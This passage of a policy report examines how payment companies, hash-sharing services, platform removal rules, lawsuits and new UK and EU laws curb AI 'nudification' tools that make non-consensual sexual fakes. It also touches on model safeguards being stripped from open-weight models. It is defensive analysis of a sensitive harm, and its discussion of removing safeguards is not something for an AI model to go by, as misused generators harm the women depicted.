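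The shortage of persistent complainants is easier to correct. A software company could calculate its losses from piracy and pay people to make test purchases, but a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude from her photograph usually doesn't know which tool he used. A public body could start purchases on her behalf, trace where the money goes and report the recipients each month, without uploading anyone's picture.

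These cases suggest that a single round of refusals would shrink the larger sites for a few weeks but leave most of them running. Repeated refusals by both payment companies and infrastructure suppliers could reduce use further, particularly among casual users.

### Lawful businesses that lose their accounts

Payment companies can quickly change how a pornography site operates. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Pornhub in December 2020 after reports of abusive videos. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos and tightened its checks on uploaders, according to Payment Expert. It removed everything from unverified accounts, so lawful videos disappeared along with abusive ones.

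Pornhub could comply because it still had a business afterwards. The same was true of Civitai, which banned models of real people after losing its card processor. A site whose main product is undressing women without their consent would have much less business left if it complied, so it is more likely to look for another way to take money. Payment pressure may therefore work better on general image services with poor safeguards than on the sites that campaigners most want to close.

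Individual performers have also continued to lose bank accounts. Mchunu (2026), in *Adult Creators Are Still Losing Bank Accounts*, reports that Chase closed Alix Lynx's accounts without giving a reason tied to her work. Bank of America closed Cherie DeVille's accounts and denied that her profession was the cause. Neither case proves discrimination. Mchunu adds that a US bank regulator reviewed the nine largest national banks and found that all nine had restricted some lawful businesses or scrutinized them more closely because of their business activities.

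Adult businesses already have few alternatives. Banxta's *Business accounts for adult companies* (2026) compares the published rules of 138 account providers. It finds that 58 exclude adult businesses, nine accept them with conditions, and 68 publish no rule. Banxta sells help with finding an account, and what a bank does may differ from its published rule. Still, a performer who loses one account may have trouble opening another, while a nudification operator can switch to cryptocurrency. A broad refusal could therefore do more lasting damage to lawful adult businesses than to the nudification operators it is meant to stop.

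Legal pressure may encourage payment companies to refuse service broadly. In July 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child abuse material on Pornhub and related sites (McGrady 2026, *Court*). Regulators are also paying more attention to what processors know about their merchants. However, an August 2025 executive order directed US bank regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking". A proposed rule on the subject would still leave banks free to make business decisions about their customers, according to PC Gamer.

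A narrower rule would avoid much of the damage. Payment companies could refuse merchants that offer to make sexual images from an uploaded photograph without verifying that the person in it has agreed. Gibson and colleagues point out that adult platforms already check performers' identity documents and review uploads, but found no such verification on any of the 20 sites. The rule would not apply to a performer selling her own pictures. Anyone wrongly refused would still need a specific reason and a person to appeal to, which DeVille and Lynx apparently did not get.

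## Whether removing images and closing sharing sites reduces the abuse

If every earlier control fails and a man makes a fake nude of his colleague, companies can still limit how many people see it by removing the picture or refusing to serve sites that exist to share such pictures.

### How a platform recognises a copy

In hash-sharing, each digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of digits that software calculates from a file. With an ordinary hash, a tiny change to the picture changes the whole fingerprint, so a resized copy looks like a different file. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints. PDQ, a method that Facebook published in 2019, works as follows:

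1. The software discards the colour and shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. It rewrites the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns.
3. It writes 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and 0 for each of the others. The hash is this string of 256 digits.
4. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their hashes differ. This count is the distance between them. A common setting treats a distance of 31 or less as a match.

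Two unrelated pictures differ at about half the positions, or 128, so they rarely match by chance.

This invented example uses shorter hashes, of 16 digits each, to make the comparison easier to follow. The platform accepts a distance of up to 2.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the reported fake | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake that the woman reported | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 0 | Yes |
| Smaller copy of the same fake | 1011 0010 1010 0101 | 2 | Yes |
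| Second fake made from the same photograph | 1001 0110 1001 0110 | 6 | No |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1010 0101 1001 | 8 | No |

The second fake shows the same woman, but the tool has drawn a different body, which changes the broad pattern of light and dark. If she is a small figure in a wide landscape, the hashes of the two fakes may well match. They could also match the hash of the original clothed photograph, so a platform that blocked the fakes might block that photograph too. If the tool has put her in a new pose or a sexual scene, the hashes will probably be far apart.

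A platform can catch more altered copies by accepting a larger distance between hashes, but it will then block more innocent pictures. No setting catches a fake that nobody has reported, because its hash isn't on the list. A platform could look for new fakes with software that detects nudity, but that software can't determine whether the person shown has consented.

### Hash-sharing services

StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults block a picture without sending it to anyone. A woman selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates its hash, and StopNCII passes only the hash to participating platforms. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service, Take It Down, for sexual pictures of people under 18. Facebook and Instagram use both.

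According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), people had used StopNCII to ask platforms to block two million images by November 2025, 97% more than in 2024, and the service had supported over 785,000 cases. The announcement does not give the number of uploads that platforms blocked, and neither service appears to publish how often its members find matches. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, since few matches could mean that the pictures never spread or that they spread on sites outside the scheme.

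The larger obstacle for synthetic NCII is that the woman needs to have a copy of the picture, or at least know it exists. SWGfL also runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which 4,390 people contacted directly in 2025. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* records only 63 reports of shared synthetic images that year, up from 58 in 2024. She explains that people often make these pictures to win their peers' approval, so the women depicted may never hear of them, and the helpline probably sees only a small part of the abuse.

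Removal works much better for pictures that someone has found. The helpline reported 20,841 images on behalf of people who contacted it in 2025, and platforms have taken down over 94% of the images it reported. Most of these were probably real photographs, but a platform can delete a fake in the same way. The figure excludes copies that nobody found, and trained staff had to send the reports, often to several sites for the same picture. Private channels, such as email and direct messages, made up 19.6% of the places where people had shared clients' images. Hash-matching can detect images there only if the service inspects what its users send, which EFF fears would threaten encryption.

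Children in the UK are reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes reports to a confidential service that the charity runs with the helpline Childline. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives the totals as 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than doubled. The abuse itself may not have doubled, because more children may have learned about the service and some of the pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

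Until recently, platforms could choose whether to join these schemes. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in 2026, requires them to hash non-consensual intimate images and share the hashes, according to Mortimer. It also creates a register of confirmed images. Mortimer's helpline had campaigned for stronger measures because some platforms, mostly overseas, refuse to remove pictures, and British authorities could not hide those pictures as they can child abuse material. Compulsory sharing should help women whose pictures keep reappearing on large platforms, but it will help less on sites that ignore British law.

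### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has criminal provisions, which took effect on 19 May 2025, and a removal rule for platforms, which took effect a year later.

The criminal part of the Act covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Someone who knowingly publishes a forgery of an adult faces up to two years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the person depicted did not consent and that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The Act exempts matters of public concern. For a forgery of a child, the maximum is three years, and the prosecutor must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, punishable by up to 18 months in prison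 if the forgery shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child.

A man who makes a fake nude of his colleague and keeps it on his phone commits no offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Britain has treated making such an image as a crime since February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't define "publish", and that a court could decide that sending the image to one friend does not count.

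The removal rule applies to websites and apps that mainly carry material from their users, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email and broadband providers. A platform must offer a way to request removal. A valid request must identify the image, state in good faith that the person shown did not consent, and include a signature and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to delete the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

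The Take It Down Act's removal rule refers to "intimate visual depictions" and never mentions forgeries, so the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that the rule doesn't cover fakes. A court seems unlikely to do so, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC, which enforces the rule, tells platforms that it covers AI-generated images.

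The other gap is in the Act's rule on copies, which requires a platform to make "reasonable efforts" to remove existing identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, says it is unclear what "reasonable efforts" means. A cropped copy may not count as "identical", even if perceptual hashing would recognise it. The Act also doesn't clearly require a platform to block the same picture if someone uploads it again. The FTC advises platforms to consider using hashing to block repeat uploads and sharing their hashes with StopNCII and Take It Down, but it doesn't present either as a duty. The new British law is stricter on this point.

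### The first months of enforcement

The FTC began by writing to 15 large platforms and technology companies in May 2026, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the coming deadline. On 19 May it opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one. The next day it warned 12 nudification services that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process. Each violation can cost a company $53,088.

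The FTC's template for its letters to nudification services treats each service as a platform that must accept removal requests. This is an odd way to apply the law, because these services mostly send pictures privately to the customer, so there may be little on the site for a victim to find and report. A service could add a working removal form and keep making fake nude images of women. The fines could still hurt operators within reach of US courts, but laws aimed at the tools themselves are a more direct way to stop them.

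The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints four months after the deadline. The agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit under the removal rule, or to have published how many complaints it has received or how quickly platforms respond. So there is no evidence yet on whether the rule makes removal faster or reduces the number of people who see a fake. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act does not say how it fits with Section 230, so a platform that the FTC sues could argue that Section 230 still protects it.

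At least one prosecution under the criminal part of the Act has led to a long sentence. James Strahler, an Ohio man, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The US Department of Justice believes he was the first person convicted under the Act. He had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. Publishing one forgery carries at most two or three years, so his other crimes probably account for much of that sentence.

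Strahler's phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, so losing any one tool would have hardly affected him. He had also threatened and harassed his victims by phone and text message, which gave them a reason to go to the police and left investigators with evidence that an anonymous poster might not leave. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn such prosecutions are becoming more difficult.

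### False reports and lawful pictures

The Act's penalties support EFF's warning about false reports. If a platform removes a picture in good faith because it appears unlawful, the Act protects the platform from claims even if the picture turns out to be lawful. If a small site sees a 1% chance of one $53,088 penalty for refusing to remove a picture, its expected cost is about $530, probably more than a single user's picture is worth to it.

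The Act gives the person who posted a picture no way to challenge a good-faith removal, as critics told Congress. US copyright law, by contrast, lets the poster answer a removal request with a counter-notice. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a number and explain the outcome, but this is meant to help the person who made the request.

Hash-sharing could make a mistaken removal more harmful. If a site removes an adult performer's picture because of a false report, then adds the hash to a shared list without checking, other platforms may block the picture too. She may not find out where the original report came from.

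Nobody has published a count of false reports under the Act, so their frequency is unknown. The Act has some protection against casual misuse, since a request needs a signature and the rule punishes only a failure to comply "reasonably". Congress could reduce the damage further by adding an appeal during which the picture stays offline. This would let a performer recover wrongly removed work with little harm to genuine victims.

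The courts may force some change to the Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. Those laws resemble the Act's criminal provisions but have no removal rule like the Act's, so the rulings are less useful for judging whether that rule is constitutional.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

Deleting a single picture leaves the site that carried it running, so campaigners have also tried to close sites that specialise in fakes. The largest known closure was that of MrDeepFakes in May 2025.

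MrDeepFakes grew because of an earlier ban. In February 2018, Reddit closed a forum for face-swapped pornography that had more than 90,000 subscribers. According to Ding and colleagues, many of its members moved to the new site, where they could watch and share fakes and get technical help. The developers of a popular face-swapping program sent people there for support.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already said he would sign. A week later MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led the provider to withdraw.

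Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether these two events reduced the sharing of fakes elsewhere. They collected weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on two pornographic sites, which they call Website A and Website B, and on a 4chan board where people ask others to find or make sexual pictures. Of the 1,000 randomly sampled opening posts they read on the 4chan board, 86.1% asked for synthetic NCII. Most of the people targeted were private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

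#### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A simple comparison of activity before and after the vote would be misleading, because a site may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the synthetic-control method, which estimates what would have happened without the event. For each section devoted to fakes, they took the other pornographic sections of the same site and looked for a weighted average of them that had followed the same path before 28 April. They then compared the two afterwards:

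gap in a given week = posts in the fakes section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are zero or positive and add up to 1. Suppose the best match is 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections have 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a later week, the method predicts 1,400 posts about fakes. If the real number is 2,100, the gap is 700.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the vote had targeted that section. They ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the vote. The p-value is the rank of the fakes section divided by the number of sections. If it ranks first of 27, p is 1/27, or about 0.037, the lowest value possible for that site.

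| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
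| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

As a share of each section's average weekly posts over the whole study, the increase is about half on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth on Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

#### Other explanations for the increase

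The study provides good evidence that sharing on these three sites did not collapse after the vote and the closure, but much weaker evidence that the two events caused the increase or that former MrDeepFakes users were responsible for it.

MrDeepFakes was too small to explain most of the increase. In about seven years, 1,880 contributors made 48,734 posts there, an average of roughly 134 a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier near the end, and its posts may not be equivalent to posts elsewhere, but most of the increase must have come from other people or from existing users who posted more.

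The timing on Website A also suggests another cause. Activity there began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote and seven before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the new law, or reacted to a British deadline on 16 March for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the average gap rose slightly, to 763 posts. This confirms that something changed in March but doesn't identify the cause.

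Better AI tools are a plausible explanation. Alibaba had released Wan in late February 2025, and image editors were improving too. The synthetic-control method removes influences that affect all sections of a site, such as a general rise in visitors, but not those that affect only the fakes. A better image generator leads people to post more AI pictures but doesn't increase posting in a section of amateur photographs, so the estimated effect of the vote and the closure would include the whole difference.

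The results from Website B fit this explanation. The section for AI-generated pictures grew, while the section for fakes showed no clear change and the celebrity section may have shrunk. MrDeepFakes was best known for fakes of celebrities, so displaced users would probably have added to those sections as well. The researchers acknowledge that users may have changed the labels they chose. The AI-generated section may also include pictures of imaginary people, which don't harm any specific person.

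A sitewide outage from 14 to 25 April complicates the comparison on 4chan. The House voted three days after the site came back, and people who had been unable to post requests may have returned with a backlog. The other boards had been offline too, which corrects for part of this, and a backlog should clear within a few weeks rather than raise the average over five months. But Civitai also banned models of real people on 22 May, so some people may have come to 4chan to ask for pictures they had previously made themselves.

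The 4chan result is also the least certain statistically. After the researchers excluded boards that made poor comparisons, only ten remained, including the request board. With ten boards, the p-value could not fall below 0.10, so even a very large increase could not meet the usual standard of 0.05. The request board changed more than the other nine, which is suggestive but could happen by chance one time in ten.

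The closure could have helped even if the total number of posts rose. If it prevented 100 posts a week while better tools added 800, the study would show an increase of 700. The study also could not measure what users lost when MrDeepFakes disappeared, such as its guides and technical help, or how many fewer people saw the fakes it had hosted. A woman whose fake had been easy to find there may be better off even if the number of new fakes elsewhere kept rising.

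#### What the study could not test

The removal rule took effect on 19 May 2026, nearly eight months after the data end. The criminal part was in force for the last four months of the study, but no one had yet been convicted under it. The study therefore measures the effect of a vote, an unenforced criminal law and the loss of one site. It counts only what people posted or requested in public, not the fakes they made and kept to themselves.

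The three sites also differ in how likely they are to obey a removal rule. Website A offers no formal way to request removal, and its web addresses and servers are linked to Belize. Website B generally complies with requests, and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it says it will not host. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, so a 48-hour deadline may achieve little there. Researchers could repeat the analysis around 19 May 2026 and track how long reported pictures stay online. If the rule works, pictures should come down faster on Website B than before, and a comparison with Website A would show whether people had started posting their fakes there instead.

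## Whether lawsuits and bans on the tools change the result

After a platform deletes a man's fake nude of his colleague, he can use the same tool to make another. Lawsuits and bans aim to stop such tools by making it expensive or criminal to run them.

### The case for outlawing the tools

In a February 2026 letter, a group of internet-safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudification tools because "this functionality serves no good purpose". Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that Thorn signed the letter, although the organisation rarely asks for an outright ban on any technology.

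An adult may lawfully want a nude image of herself or of a partner who has agreed. An operator could serve these customers by verifying consent, but Gibson and colleagues found no such check on any of the 20 sites they studied. A ban with an exception for verified consent would therefore place little burden on lawful users.

Many operators also know what they are selling. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, found a company advertising that its services could undress "any girl" and offering a "schoolgirl" option.

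A woman shown in a fake nude can seldom sue the tool's operator herself. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to work out which website made a particular image. A public authority can avoid this problem by suing over what a site offers to everyone. Prosecuting users does not shut down the tool. In 2024 a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, but Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make the images was still online.

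Supporters of a ban can also point out that voluntary action often doesn't last. App stores and advertising platforms have repeatedly acted after bad publicity, but researchers have found more tools a few months later. A legal duty remains after press attention ends, though it helps only if an authority enforces it.

### Three campaigns against operators

| Campaign | Sites closed or blocked | What returned | Money |
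|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, from August 2024 | 11 of the 16 original sites, at least in California | No published count | $100,000 penalty from one operator |
| Meta, from June 2025 | The known sites were offline, probably before the suit | None found by mid-June 2025 | $289,200 claimed; no payment reported |
| Australia, from September 2025 | Six services withdrew from the country; a seventh agreed to comply | Three, under new owners and with age checks | No penalty reported |

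#### San Francisco

The 16 websites that Chiu sued received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Their operators were in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere, and many had hidden their identities. ABC7 News reported in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* that Chiu's office traced some of the operators by contacting the search and payment companies they relied on.

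By June 2025 ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. One operator, Briver, had settled. MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025) says that Briver accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty. Only one more site closed in the next eight months. By February 2026 San Francisco had served eight defendants and settled with two of them. It expected at least three others to face default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Even with those judgments, the city might struggle to make an absent company obey or pay.

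The count of 11 closures probably overstates the effect, because a site that blocks visitors from California can still serve everyone else. The city has not said how many sites closed completely. Indicator found that traffic to the leading sites rose slightly between spring and autumn 2025, so the closures did not visibly shrink the market.

A $100,000 penalty like Briver's would not deter a large operator. It is about 1.5% of the $6.5 million in sales implied by one big site's claims about its affiliate programme, although Briver may have been much smaller. The permanent ban probably matters more than the penalty.

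The suit has not resolved whether the US Constitution protects these tools. Legal experts warned of First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). One defendant, Richard Tang, argued that his tool was protected speech and that Section 230 shielded him, as Particle.news summarised in *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He later settled. Settlements and default judgments rarely test such arguments, so another operator can still raise them.

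#### Meta

Meta sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company, with the narrower aim of stopping it from advertising nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had placed more than 87,000 prohibited ads by February 2025. Meta sought $289,200, or about $3.30 an ad. No judgment appears to have been published.

A few days after Meta announced the suit, the investigative group Bellingcat found the apps' websites offline or showing maintenance notices. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that one site had been accessible until April. Someone who answered the apps' support email said the team had decided to close months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That account is hard to check, but the sites seem to have gone down before Meta sued.

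The suit did not deter other advertisers either. The app network that AI Forensics traced in 2026 ran almost as many ads on Meta as Joy Timeline had.

#### Australia

eSafety got results faster. In September 2025 it warned a British company whose services were enabling people to make child sexual exploitation material. By November the company had withdrawn three services from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. In May 2026 eSafety gave another service 14 days to add age checks, and that service and two associated ones withdrew. A seventh promised in June to comply. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* describes these seven as the most widely used in the country.

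The operators lost little traffic by leaving Australia. The ten largest sites in ISD's study received about 54 million visits a month, and 100,000 visits would be only 0.2% of that. If the operators had stayed, eSafety could have sought penalties of up to A$49.5 million and told search engines to delist them.

The first three services later came back with new owners and age checks. The checks should protect some schoolgirls, because pupils had used these services against their classmates. But an adult who passes the age check may still be able to make a fake nude of a colleague, since the rules that eSafety enforced in 2026 concern children's access to sexual material. In September 2025 the Australian government said it intended to ban the tools themselves. eSafety has not published figures on whether Australians moved to smaller sites.

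An Australian court has imposed a larger penalty on one user than San Francisco obtained from Briver. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* reports that Anthony Rotondo admitted posting fakes on MrDeepFakes. The penalty, in Australian dollars, was for posting particular pictures and did not affect the tools used to make them.

### The companies behind the sites

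Operators can often avoid lawsuits because of how they organise their businesses. ISD could identify only 14 companies across the 181 sites it studied, with registrations in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in a place with transparent ownership and governance. An authority may therefore need help from several countries just to learn whom to sue. If one company takes the money and another provides the service, as at one of the busiest sites, an order against the first may not bind the second.

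Joy Timeline had a similar structure. Bellingcat found that a second Hong Kong company, Soul friendship, had published one of the apps in Apple's store. The same two people owned both companies: one held 90% of Joy Timeline and 10% of Soul friendship, and the other held the reverse. A third company, in mainland China, had registered the app's trademark in the United States.

Each Hong Kong company had issued shares worth only HK$100, or about US$13. Joy Timeline may have had other assets, but Meta could win its full claim and find little to collect. Meta might also have to sue again if the owners advertised through Soul friendship.

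A successful suit can achieve more when one owner runs many sites, because an order that bars that person from running any nudification site could close the whole group at once. Bellingcat found 158 web addresses registered to Joy Timeline, of which 29 appeared to belong to nudification sites. ISD's study found a dozen or more groups of linked sites, which suggests the same pattern. The order may stop being effective if the operator sells the business, and the return of the Australian services shows that a tool can keep operating after a change of owner.

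Disclosure rules can help investigators find these connections. EU law requires Apple to verify and display contact details for companies that sell apps in the EU. The US App Store page for another Soul friendship app gave only the company's name, but the Dutch page also gave an address, which matched the one in Joy Timeline's web registrations.

### What the new laws reach

Britain and the European Union passed laws in 2026 that cover the tools as well as the pictures. The table compares them with some existing rules elsewhere.

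| Who is bound | Britain | European Union | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Possibly, if a reasonable person would think the model was made or supplied for this use | Yes, if abusive output is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate | Arkansas Act 827 addresses developers without reasonable safeguards |
| Tool operator | Yes; up to three years in prison | Yes; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Australia requires age checks and safeguards against child abuse material |
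| Intermediary | Hosts must act once they know of a tool | Other EU rules apply to large platforms | Australia's codes cover app stores and search engines |
| User | Making or requesting a fake is a separate crime | The AI Act generally exempts private use | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing, not making |

#### The British offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images of a person. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence could cover a LoRA as well as a website. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied it for that use. A general image model would probably fall outside the offence unless its developer promoted or adapted it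 for nudification.

The accused has a defence if he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A tick-box asking customers to confirm consent would be a weak defence, since an operator could do much more. If a company commits the offence, directors who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it are also guilty, so a shell company offers them less protection.

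The offence also covers British companies that act abroad. This matters because eSafety's first target was British and one of the busiest sites in ISD's study has a company registered in England. Prosecutors will find it harder to reach an operator with no company, staff or assets in Britain.

Hosting companies commit no offence by storing a customer's tool if they did not know what it was and remove it promptly once they find out. A host would therefore lose this exemption if a researcher or regulator told it which of its customers run nudification tools and it did nothing, though prosecutors would still have to prove the rest of the offence. The section does not mention payment companies.

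A separate British offence covers tools for making child sexual abuse images. As of July 2026, the official text listed it as not yet in force.

#### The European ban

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which it published in July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits anyone from supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

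This wording could make almost any image generator illegal, so the law limits when the ban applies to a provider. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". A general chatbot can therefore stay on the market if its provider adds effective safeguards. The law thus requires model-level safeguards but leaves authorities and courts to decide how good they must be.

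Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who deliberately modifies an open-weight model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This rule partly answers AlgorithmWatch's objection that developers should not be liable for every misuse, but it makes the ban hard to enforce when the person who removed the safeguards is an anonymous forum user.

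### The first day of the European ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect, although operators had had more than four months' notice. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. They would therefore lose far more visits by leaving the EU than by leaving Australia.

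Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard was asking users to confirm they had consent. Green members of the European Parliament said in a press release that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards (Grüne, 2026). The test does not quite prove this, because a site might treat a photograph of a real person differently. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or create a legally protected test using real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

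At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The label could be wrong, but it is rare direct evidence of which models commercial tools use. If the label is right, the EU's rules would make an operator who removed Qwen's safeguards responsible for the modified version. If the model undressed people without modification, authorities could also ask under those rules whether Alibaba's safeguards were adequate.

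NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that one day into the ban, only one of the ten sites seemed to have closed, and that site was governed by Estonian law. The threat of large fines had not persuaded most leading operators to leave, though one day is too short to judge a ban. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

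National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and the European Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, while Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began. Operators can therefore expect very different treatment in different countries, at least at first.

### Whether the law can work alone

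Results so far suggest that lawsuits and bans can push operators out of one place but rarely end the business. They have had more effect on companies with a large lawful business to protect. For example, Grok's restrictions on X came within two weeks of the first official investigation, whereas San Francisco was still trying to serve one defendant 18 months after it sued.

Enforcing the law also depends on information from intermediaries. San Francisco needed help from search and payment companies to identify operators, and Bellingcat connected two companies partly through details that Apple had to publish. A regulator is more likely to find the right defendant if it can compel suppliers to disclose who pays for a site's hosting or who receives its money.

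A ban on supplying nudification tools can make it easier for intermediaries to refuse them service. A payment company, for example, can refuse a tool without deciding which kinds of sexual material it finds acceptable, and the refusal has a clear legal basis that the merchant can challenge.

Legal pressure on an intermediary achieves only what the underlying rule requires, as a small example from Australia shows. After the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms in 2025 to require people who upload models to reduce the risk that others will use them to make child sexual exploitation material. eSafety can take action if the company does not enforce those terms. But the change did not cover sexual images of adults, and popular image-editing tools on the site would still make them in June 2026.

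The European Commission has also turned to intermediaries. As the ban took effect, it said it had formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification tools. The nine sites still online relied on mainstream suppliers, including Cloudflare and Google. Mantzarlis and Shultz also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

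## What carries over to other kinds of misuse

Criminals also use generative AI to make child sexual abuse material, imitate people's voices and break into computers, and many researchers fear that it will help someone build a biological weapon. Whether the lessons of nudification apply to these cases depends on who the users are, what they need from other companies, and how much harm a single successful user can do.

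### When each approach works best

Choke points are suited to curbing nudification partly because so many of its users are casual. People who start because a tool is free and easy to use, as many did with Grok, are likely to stop when access becomes harder.

Nudification tools are products for sale, so their operators depend on other companies. A partial reduction is also worth having, because a control that stops half the men who would have made a fake spares roughly half the women, even if the other men go ahead.

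Model-level safeguards matter more when nobody downstream can block the misuse, as with home users who keep their pictures to themselves. They are also more attractive when a single success would be intolerable, because measures that discourage casual users won't stop a determined person. But model-level safeguards may not stop that person either, since determined people are the most likely to take the trouble to retrain a filtered model.

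Both approaches need someone who can recognise the misuse. This is difficult for nudification because a photograph can't show whether the person in it consented. For other kinds of misuse, harmful requests may be much easier to identify, or almost impossible.

### Child sexual abuse material

Hosts and payment companies don't have to judge consent when sexual images are of children, so they can refuse anyone who sells such images. This poses much less risk to lawful businesses than a broad rule on adult material does.

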